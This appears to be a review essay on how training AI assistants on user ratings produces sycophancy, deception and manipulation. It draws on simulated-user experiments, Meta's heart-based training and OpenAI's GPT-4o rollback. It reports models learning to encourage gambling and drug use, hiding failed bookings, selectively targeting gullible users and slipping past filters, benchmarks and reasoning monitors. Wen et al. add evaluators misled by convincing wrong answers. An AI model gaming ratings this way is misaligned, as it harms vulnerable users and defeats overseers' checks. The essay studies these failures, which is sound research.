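In each round, the current model holds thousands of conversations with simulated users. A second language model, prompted to take the user's point of view, rates every reply from 1 to 10. The top 1/16 of conversations by average rating count as thumbs up, and the bottom 1/16 as thumbs down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then trains the model to make replies from the thumbs-up conversations more probable, relative to a reference copy of the model, and replies from the thumbs-down conversations less probable. The updated model starts the next round, and training continues until the ratings stop rising.

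Williams and colleagues ranked the conversations because language models were very bad at giving a thumbs up or down only occasionally, as real users do. Ranking probably makes the signal cleaner than real ratings such as Meta's hearts, because the labels always mark the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct also supplied the users' ratings in three of the four settings, and wrote their follow-up messages in the two settings where the conversation continued. In the fourth, advice on risky actions, Llama wasn't realistic enough, so GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, supplied the ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. No run repeated a situation, so the assistant couldn't succeed by memorising answers.

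| Setting | What the simulated user brings | Assistant's turns | What training taught the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A harmful habit or temptation, such as gambling or theft, and a wish for approval | 1 | To encourage the behaviour |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, event or restaurant, which fails out of the user's sight | 2 | To hide the failure |
| Advice on actions | Doubt about trying something risky for the first time, such as smoking | 2 | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
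| Politics | A question that reveals the user's political opinions | 1 | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained assistant called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

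KTO can only reinforce replies that the model produces, and the original model would hardly ever have produced that one. The calculation for single replies suggested that a very low starting rate gives some protection, but repeated rounds seem to weaken it. If a slightly more encouraging reply gets the best rating, similar replies become common, and the next round can select the most encouraging of those.

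The booking assistant hid failures by claiming that the booking had gone through, talking the user out of wanting it, or carrying on as if it hadn't tried yet, for instance by asking for more details. The simulated error messages included an instruction not to suggest booking after an error. That instruction may have made the assistant more likely to talk users out of booking, so the experiment may overstate how readily ratings alone would produce this tactic.

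In the advice setting, the assistant's first reply could affect later ratings by changing what the user did. GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that the user would take the risky action, and the simulation used that probability to decide at random whether they did. Users who took the action had a good experience, which tended to raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. Both replies received the conversation's average rating, so the first reply got credit for approval that came only after the user had acted. In the bluffing model, a reply similarly raises later ratings through its effect on trust. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic to assume that harmful actions lead to better ratings.

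The behaviour also carried over to settings the assistant had not been trained on. When Williams and colleagues tested an assistant trained only on the advice setting in the booking setting, it consistently lied about bookings. Training also increased harmful behaviour in three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, although the team tuned those runs less carefully. An earlier version of the method, which trained only on the best conversations, gave similar results, but training was slower and less reliable.

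### Targeting 2% of users

At first, every simulated user was gameable, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. This is implausible in therapy conversations, because many people who want to quit gambling would dislike an assistant that told them to keep gambling. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed in users who rated such replies badly. Each opening message came with notes on the user, as if the assistant remembered earlier conversations. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the assistant, and the others as independent.

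When only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. The gameable users received nearly as much harmful advice as when they made up a much larger share of the population.

A hypothetical example shows why treating users differently can raise a model's average rating. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and honest advice 8. If 2% of users are gameable, giving everyone honest advice gets an average rating of 7.92, and giving everyone encouragement gets 2.14. Encouraging only the gameable users and giving everyone else honest advice gets 8.02, the highest possible average.

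A developer would hardly notice the 0.1-point improvement over honest advice in overall satisfaction figures. Training can still produce this gain because it adjusts replies to each message and the accompanying notes. The formula for the optimal policy, π*(y | x), gives a separate distribution for each conversation x, and the share of gameable users in the population doesn't appear in it. With the numbers above, encouragement has the higher expected rating whenever the user is more than about 55% likely to be gameable, given the assistant's information.

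The share of gameable users does matter when the assistant can't tell them apart from other users. In one follow-up, half the users were gameable, but both groups started with identical messages, so only their later replies could reveal the difference. The assistant behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Williams and colleagues expect these figures to change with the share of gameable users.

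The assistant can also learn to target users through cues unrelated to gullibility. When the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the assistant learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have triggered the model's earlier safety training. When they removed the notes and made the opening messages hard to tell apart, the assistant struggled to distinguish the two groups with one turn of conversation but had no trouble with two. These follow-ups used an even mix of users, so they don't show that training would find a subtle cue if only 2% of users were gameable.

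In a post about the paper, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up a tiny part of its training data. If 2% of the million examples Meta assembled came from gameable users, that would be 20,000 examples. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) supports the general point with a different threat, users who deliberately give misleading feedback. A small amount of this feedback was enough to make a model spread false information.

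The intent criterion for manipulation requires a systematic pattern that serves an objective, and the targeting experiment also provides fairly direct evidence of such a pattern. When Williams and colleagues changed only the character traits in a user's notes, the same model switched from appropriate advice to encouragement.

### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. In the first sycophancy test, the model answers quiz questions with and without a hint about the user's opinion. In the second, it gives feedback on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems, with and without a hint that the user wrote or likes them. In the toxicity test, it completes 400 unfinished sentences.

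Scores hardly changed after training. They got slightly worse for models trained on therapy talk or politics with only gameable users, and stayed about the same for the booking models. In the advice setting, sycophancy scores improved while the harmful behaviour increased. When 2% of therapy users were gameable, the scores matched those of the original model.

The tests contain no notes about a gullible user and no request to approve of gambling, so they lack the cue that triggers the behaviour. In the discussion below their post, Williams and colleagues guessed that adding the gameable users' traits to the test prompts would make the scores much worse, but they hadn't tried it. A developer would also have to know which traits to add, and would be unlikely to think of one like favourite colour.

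Newer tests measure manipulation more directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) had people in the US, the UK and India talk with a model about public policy, finance or health. It recorded the manipulative techniques the model used and the changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. A test like this could detect manipulation that a quiz would miss, but only if some participants gave the cues the model had learned to respond to.

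Another recent test, *FIGS* (2026), measures sycophancy over several turns with a language model as the user. Changing the simulated user barely affected the results. Depending on the simulator, one assistant failed in 38–42% of conversations, another in 57–64% and a third in 67–72%. This is some evidence that measured sycophancy isn't just a quirk of one simulator. But *FIGS* tests finished models, and a simulator's quirks may matter more in training, where thousands of examples reward the assistant for exploiting them.

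### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two countermeasures. The first mixed safety data into every round of training, using public datasets in which people had compared safer and less safe replies. This reduced the harm only slightly in some settings, even when safety data made up to 75% of the training examples. In therapy conversations, it improved scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests without reducing the harmful behaviour, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought it worked.

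The second countermeasure was a filter in which GPT-4o-mini judged each conversation and removed harmful ones before training. Williams and colleagues tried giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried adding some removed conversations back as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

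In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from claiming false success, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking. Williams and colleagues had told the judge that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. The judge still let the steering through, perhaps because a remark about bad weather in New York looks like ordinary advice. Users would discover a false confirmation at the airport, but if they were persuaded not to travel, they may never learn that the booking tool had failed.

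In the therapy and politics conversations, the filter failed in a different way. The judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still became harmful. Williams and colleagues think it extrapolated from the conversations that remained. Among replies mild enough to pass the filter, the slightly more encouraging ones got better ratings, and training moved the assistant further in that direction. By the end of training, the judge was rejecting almost all of the therapy conversations.

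A developer tracking rejections would probably notice a rate close to 100%, but if the assistant misbehaved with only 2% of users, the rate might never rise much above 2%. The extrapolation also shows that removing the worst examples leaves the order of the others unchanged, which is a weakness of filtering in general. The penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose would change that order, but it needs a reliable detector as much as a filter does, and the booking result shows how training can move towards whatever the detector misses.

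### What the models wrote when asked to reason

Williams and colleagues also had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before it answered. Training had never involved such reasoning, so the model could in principle have used it to identify harmful advice before giving it, but the model almost never did.

Nearly all the written reasoning justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, the opening message said that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully if he took methamphetamine. Williams and colleagues report that the model still recommended the drug, with the reasoning that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". They call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of coming up with reasons for a conclusion one already favours. In rare cases, the reasoning contained an explicit harmful motive.

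These reasoning traces are weaker evidence than the change in behaviour between users. The instructions told the model to keep asking itself why until it reached its deepest motivation, which may have produced some of the more dramatic passages. Written reasoning may also not reflect how the model arrived at its answer. Developers who monitor the reasoning for stated bad intentions would miss most of these cases. In the booking setting, asking for written reasoning also changed the behaviour, as the assistant stopped inventing confirmations but still didn't mention the error.

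### Were the ratings rigged?

One objection is that Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that made simulated users reward bad replies, so the assistant only learned the behaviour they had chosen to reward. They also made the booking tool fail every time.

Williams and colleagues say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge under plausible conditions, not to estimate how often it happens. The model learned to target the 2% of simulated users whose ratings could be gamed, so their argument requires only a small minority of such users in the real world. They list several reasons to expect such a minority. People may like having their opinions confirmed, rate before the consequences appear, be unable to see what the assistant did, or deliberately steer it towards harm.

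This is a good answer to the objection that most users are too sensible for the result to matter, and the records of Claude conversations described earlier also suggest that some users approve of replies that serve them badly. The answer is less convincing about how strong the effect would be. The simulated gameable users were prompted to reward bad replies, while real people are less predictable and few of them rate replies at all. The raters were also language models, in most settings the same model as the assistant. PRISM-X, a study covered in the next section, found that simulated users behave unlike people.

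The experiments also don't show whether training would find a policy that cultivates trust for the sake of later ratings. In the main experiments, conversations lasted one or two turns and each began with a new user, so no user could come to trust the assistant over weeks and check it less. In exploratory runs of up to ten turns, training was unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm than in the short conversations. Williams and colleagues attribute this to the training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long horizons improve. Their results do show that real training can find a policy that exploits ratings within a conversation when those ratings don't match how much the user benefits.

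### Misleading real evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a similar effect on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models against automatic rewards, then had human evaluators judge answers from before and after training. The evaluators were closer to annotators than to users, since they judged answers to set tasks and the models had no information about who was judging.

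In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained one version with a reward model based on human judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. In the second task, a model wrote programs, which earned a reward if they passed the two simplest of the available tests. The team chose this reward because their evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple tests.

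For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements and didn't know whether the model had written an answer before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
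|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but the answers became only slightly more correct. The last column measures over-reliance, which Wen and colleagues calculated only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, to make the comparison fair. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators of the reading task did worse than chance.

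The evaluators were just as careful with the trained models' answers. They used the full three minutes for the reading task either way, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Depending on the task and reward, between 71% and 90% of them made more errors when judging the trained model. The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the simple tests people tried. In one example, its program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the official ones. The earlier model's program passed 58% of the official tests and contained an error that was easy to spot.

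Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers from the model's internal activity. They used a method that had identified deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on these answers.

### A challenge to the reading result

Wen and colleagues claim that ordinary training produced these effects. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute this after examining the code. The reward models for the reading task never saw the passage, so they couldn't check whether an argument was true. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the passage, which in more than 85% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

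Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose to over 70%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the setup besides the missing text.

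They didn't repeat the human evaluation, the training with the task-specific reward or the programming experiment. They did find that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming experiment had been cut short. Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward models to imitate judges who have no time to read it, and that shortened inputs are common in practice.

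Both sides accept that evaluators approved more wrong answers from the trained models, but they dispute what ordinary training does. The corrected run suggests that training improves accuracy when the reward can draw on the evidence and the model has enough information to answer. A developer's reward model for factual questions can often have that evidence. A user who can't see that a booking failed can rate only how the reply sounds, which is closer to the original setup.

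The criticism also weakens one argument for the simulated experiments. Williams and colleagues had cited the results of Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people, and argued that gaming should be even easier with users because the assistant knows something about them. Micah Carroll, a joint first author of the paper on the simulated experiments, is one of the three critics. All three still consider it clear that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

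### Later training with simulated users

Training against simulated users has since become a more common way to improve assistants in multi-turn conversations, mostly to make them more useful. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trains assistants this way and warns that an assistant trained against a role-playing language model may fail with real people because it has seen only a narrow range of conversations.

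These projects reward models for different things, so the incentive to please also differs. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains an assistant in conversation with a fixed user simulator but rewards it for completing tasks, so the assistant benefits from satisfying the simulated user only to the extent that doing so helps with the task. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, study a more worrying incentive, in which models compete for an audience's approval, and describe the result as emergent misalignment.

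*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) comes closest to optimising satisfaction over a conversation. In one condition, the reward was the simulated user's own rating, averaged over all turns, and in another it came from an outside judge. The assistant was again small, with 1.5 billion parameters. The paper scores the trained assistants on how well their replies satisfy a checklist, and those trained with its own simulators scored highest on average. The checklist can measure whether an assistant follows requests better, but not whether users rely on it when they shouldn't.

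A search in October 2026 found no replication of the targeting experiment on newer models, and no training experiment in which a simulated user's trust carried over between conversations. Such an experiment would need simulated users who remember past errors and check less as their trust grows, and a reward that counts ratings over many conversations. Researchers could then compare assistants trained over short and long horizons, to test whether the long-horizon assistants flag their doubts to new users but bluff once those users stop checking.

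## Systems trained on ratings from real users

By 2023, Chai, an app for chatting with AI characters, was optimising its chatbots for engagement with real users. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine and colleagues (2023) used signals from users' interactions to label past replies automatically, then trained a reward model on the labels. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message, and the reward model rejected the low-scoring ones. In live tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%.

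Chai's reward model learned what kept users talking, which may differ from what they approved of. Meta trained an assistant on its users' approval, and one result was that the assistant cut conversations short.

### Hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues considered hearts, thumbs up and thumbs down as training signals for Meta AI. They chose hearts partly because hearts had the strongest link with retention, defined as a new user being active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of replies a user hearted on their first day was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down. The analysis controlled for how many messages people sent on the first day. But people who like an assistant probably press more hearts and also come back more, so the link doesn't show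 that better-liked replies make people return.

Given one reply with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the hearted reply higher 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling factual from non-factual replies, and Han and colleagues expected it to improve only tone or style. It also sometimes marked down justified refusals, because users seldom give a heart to an assistant that refuses their request. Filtering such cases out of the training data hardly helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to counter the bias.

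Meta trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In all three, training put a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, as annotators judge it, and 0.3 on safety. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each one.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
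| Hearts from users, compared with no weight | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Predicted helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The 95% confidence interval for that increase is 19% to 37%. For the version with a weight of 0.1, the interval is 1% to 19%, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. One user can send many prompts, so a few enthusiasts could account for many of the 97 extra hearts.

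Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little on a scale without a natural zero. If the scores are log-odds, as in InstructGPT's reward model, annotators would prefer the original version's reply about 52% of the time for the smaller drop and about 56% for the larger. Users therefore gave the most hearts to the version that annotators would probably have liked slightly less, though this doesn't show which group judged better.

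### Saying goodbye too early

The heart-trained assistants started saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving. One answered a greeting by saying it had been nice to chat. The version with a weight of 0.3 repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

People often give a heart as they close a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The reward model can't distinguish hearts given for the farewell from hearts given for the conversation before it. The training setup also did little to discourage pointless goodbyes, because each reward had its own set of prompts and replies to the heart-reward prompts weren't scored for helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest that future training could apply the heart reward only when the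 helpfulness score is also high.

The farewells explain little of the 28% gain in hearts. If replies with "bye" still get hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to total hearts. Most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone, since reply length hardly changed. A developer who removed the farewells would therefore keep most of the extra hearts but would still not know whether the replies deserved them.

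Chai's reward favoured whatever prolonged a conversation, while Meta's favoured whatever resembled a happy ending to one. Ending conversations early would, if anything, reduce the time people spend with the assistant, so feedback gaming does not necessarily increase use. A company that monitored only for excessive use would miss gaming of this kind.

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. In the Claude conversations described earlier, potentially disempowering replies were most common when the topic was relationships and lifestyle. Han and colleagues give two examples of replies that their reward model scored highly, and in both the assistant tells the user that it will be there for them. Such replies might encourage people to depend on the assistant, but the live test counted only hearts, not whether the answers were correct, whether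 users acted on them, or how much users trusted the assistant.

Han and colleagues also propose using the reward model to decide which versions to release. Across ten earlier versions that Meta had not optimised directly for hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. A company that screened releases this way would select for hearts even if it never trained on them. The team recommends combining the score with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because the score alone mainly captures a positive tone.

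### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

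In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training in more detail. OpenAI combines several rewards, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory of users and used more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

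Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's tests with fixed sets of prompts. In an A/B test, the small share of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the A/B test preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the new version was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users excessively. Three employees recalled that the team had set up an internal chat channel to discuss the problem.

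OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings twice, first to train the update and then, along with other A/B test results, to decide whether to release it. If users approve of replies that serve them badly, more of their ratings can't reveal the problem. OpenAI needed evidence that didn't depend on users' approval, and of that evidence, only its expert testers' doubts correctly indicated a problem.

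### What OpenAI knew and what it guessed

OpenAI knows what it changed, what its tests showed and how the released model behaved, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. In an "early assessment", it wrote that the combined changes had weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. This is plausible, since a reward for accuracy can outweigh raters' preference for agreement only while it has enough weight. But OpenAI's account doesn't include a comparison with a version of the update trained without the thumbs reward, which would show how much that reward contributed.

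Employees were more definite when they spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. They said OpenAI's teams had concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, but the article has no measurements to support this either. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

The restored version dated from March, and Altman's remark that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic applied to it as well. If the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was new in April, as OpenAI's wording suggests, it can't explain why the March version was sycophantic.

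Users' choices between pairs of answers, a different kind of judgement, might explain it. People involved in the training told the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers, then trained updates of GPT-4o on their choices (republished by To Vima, February 2026). An earlier *Journal* article, *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), gives the method's internal name as "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some employees had warned that overusing the choices could make the model unsafe, but engineers continued to rely on them because the model was so popular. These accounts come from unnamed people, but they fit Wen and colleagues' finding that human evaluators' approval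 rose much more than the accuracy of the answers.

The episode also gives mixed support to the argument that developers' concern for their reputation keeps assistants honest. Public ridicule led OpenAI to withdraw the April version within days. But the March version, whose flattery was less obvious, remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with the less validating GPT-5.

### What companies have said since

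After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, it wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback", but did not explain the change. It was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, and still treated whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT was useful to them. In an addendum to GPT-5's safety documentation that October, OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance, which its release process had not covered in April.

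But OpenAI also faced commercial pressure to appeal to users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals", according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting quoted in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. In its 2026 release notes, OpenAI describes GPT-5.3 Instant as directly reflecting user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow. This could mean that OpenAI trained on ratings or only that its designers read complaints, so its public statements don't show how much weight user ratings have in training today.

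Han and colleagues at Meta would like to optimise for retention, engagement and trust in future. This would lengthen the time horizon of training, as would weighing long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI has promised to do. In the bluffing model, a longer horizon favours honesty only if users eventually discover enough of the errors. Rewarding trust directly would be even riskier unless the company also checked whether the assistant deserved it.

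### What people reward in their own conversations

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines more closely which traits ratings reward. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with AI models and rated the replies. They were paid, like annotators, but they rated replies to their own messages, as users do. Kirk and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on these ratings. Two years later, they brought back 530 of the participants to try the results.

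The study compared four models. The first was the original Llama model, which already had Meta's general preference training. The second was fine-tuned on all participants' ratings together. The third, the personalised model, was also fine-tuned on ratings, but its training produced a short numerical code for each participant, which the model receives with that person's messages. This training made the replies a participant preferred more likely than the ones they rejected, both with the participant's own code and with a generic one. The fourth had no extra training and instead received a written description of the person in its prompt.

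Each participant talked with all four models about a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing. They didn't know which model was which.

| Model | Chosen as the best first reply | Average rating compared with the original (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuning on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | – |
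| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from training on ratings, and personalisation added only about 1.5 points. Participants tended to prefer longer replies, which explains part of the fine-tuned models' advantage.

To see what else had changed, Kirk and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.4, grade the replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy, 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool) and 0.46 higher for specificity (concrete content suited to the question). Each trait was associated with higher ratings even after the researchers accounted for length and the other traits.

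Users rated the two fine-tuned models about 7 points higher on average than the other two. Each trait's contribution can be estimated by multiplying its change by its link with ratings: about 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. The split is only approximate because these links are correlations, but it suggests that users mostly rewarded substance and, to a lesser extent, flattery. The experiment didn't check facts, so some of the specific replies may have been wrong.

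Unlike the raters in the rail-pass example, the participants didn't reward replies for taking clear positions, and the fine-tuned models hedged slightly more than the others. This is some evidence that ratings don't always favour confidence. However, the participants mostly discussed values, controversies and feelings, where a firm opinion can put people off. Someone who asks about a train ticket may still prefer a firm answer.

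The experiment comes close to testing Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produce more sycophancy than annotators' ratings. Extra training on prompt writers' ratings made an already trained model more sycophantic. A full test would compare that model with one given the same amount of extra training on independent annotators' ratings.

### How simulated users differ

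Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the person's profile. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the humans did. But they picked the same favourite as the person they were playing only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People's own scores and rankings gave the same favourite 69% of the time.

| | Human users | Simulated users |
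|---|---|---|
| Share of first choices for the model in the first position | 24% | 45% |
| Share of first choices for the model in the last position | 29% | 7% |
| Sycophancy of the user's own messages (1–10) | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Naturalness of the user's own messages (1–10) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Change in the model's next reply when the user is one point more sycophantic | +0.15 | −0.08 |

The last row is the most relevant to training with simulated users. When a human became more sycophantic, the model's next reply tended to become more sycophantic too, and a more sycophantic reply made the human slightly more so. With simulated users, the model instead became less sycophantic in response. Training or testing with simulated users could therefore miss how sycophancy builds up in real conversations.

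Humans and simulated users favoured sycophantic models to about the same degree. This supports the basic premise of the experiments by Williams and colleagues, but not the size of the effects they found. Kirk and colleagues simulated users with a fairly simple method, and more advanced simulators may behave more like people.

### Sycophancy, manipulation and over-reliance

The evidence is strongest for sycophancy, because Kirk and colleagues compared models with and without training on ratings and found more sycophancy after training. The average increase was modest, at half a point, and they trained a small model. The flattery produced by the GPT-4o update was much more obvious, but its cause is less certain. The Meta experiment found a warmer tone, but an assistant can be cheerful without agreeing with users' mistakes.

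Meta's farewells meet two of the four criteria for manipulation that Carroll and colleagues collected. The assistant had an incentive to produce them, and they became more common as the weight on hearts increased, which suggests a systematic pattern. But an unnecessary goodbye hardly misleads anyone. GPT-4o's behaviour comes closer to manipulation. OpenAI acknowledged that the April version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A user who mistakes its praise for an honest assessment can also make a bad decision as a result.

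None of these cases provides evidence that a deployed assistant learned to pick out susceptible users, although the simulated experiments would lead us to expect it. The personalised model in PRISM-X has a separate code for each participant, so researchers could check whether it gives the most flattery to the participants who rewarded flattery in 2023.

The evidence for over-reliance consists mainly of individual cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. In cases they describe, ChatGPT told an accountant that he was living in a computer simulation, and told a recruiter that he had discovered a formula that would break the internet and should contact national security agencies. According to To Vima, the Human Line Project, a support group, has collected 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o.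 But GPT-4o was the default model in the most popular chatbot until August 2025, so it would appear in many of the cases even if it were no worse than other models. Some users also credit it with great benefits. One man told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, partly because it had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. More than 20,000 people signed petitions in protest, and Fortune (2026) reports that some users tried to recreate the model on their own computers. These users' attachment would count as a success if the model were rewarded for user satisfaction, but it doesn't show whether they relied on the model more than its answers warranted.

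Meta's live test assigned users to the three versions at random. The team could therefore have measured whether training on hearts increased over-reliance by also asking a sample of users factual questions and recording which of the assistant's wrong answers they accepted.

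## Whether pleasing assistants raise trust and reliance in people

In the formal models, behaviour that earns good ratings also raises trust, and people who trust an assistant more rely on it more. Experiments have tested parts of this chain by measuring whether participants say they trust the assistant, say they would use it again, actually use it again, or accept its wrong answers. Only accepting wrong answers is over-reliance in the strict sense, and the best-known experiments provide the least evidence about it.

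The researchers made their assistants agreeable by instructing them or by adjusting the model directly. None of the effects depends on training with user ratings, so they show how people respond to a pleasing assistant regardless of how it became pleasing.

### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts in which people had asked a Reddit forum whether they behaved badly and the forum had decided that they did. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

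For statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that gave a clear verdict. But the typical model gave a clear verdict on only about 1,430 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed the act in roughly a tenth of them. For general requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models "48%" more. The paper plots this as a difference from the human rate, so it probably means 48 percentage points more, which would put the models at about 87%. The headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans, matches the average of 51, 47 and 48, so it is probably in percentage points too.

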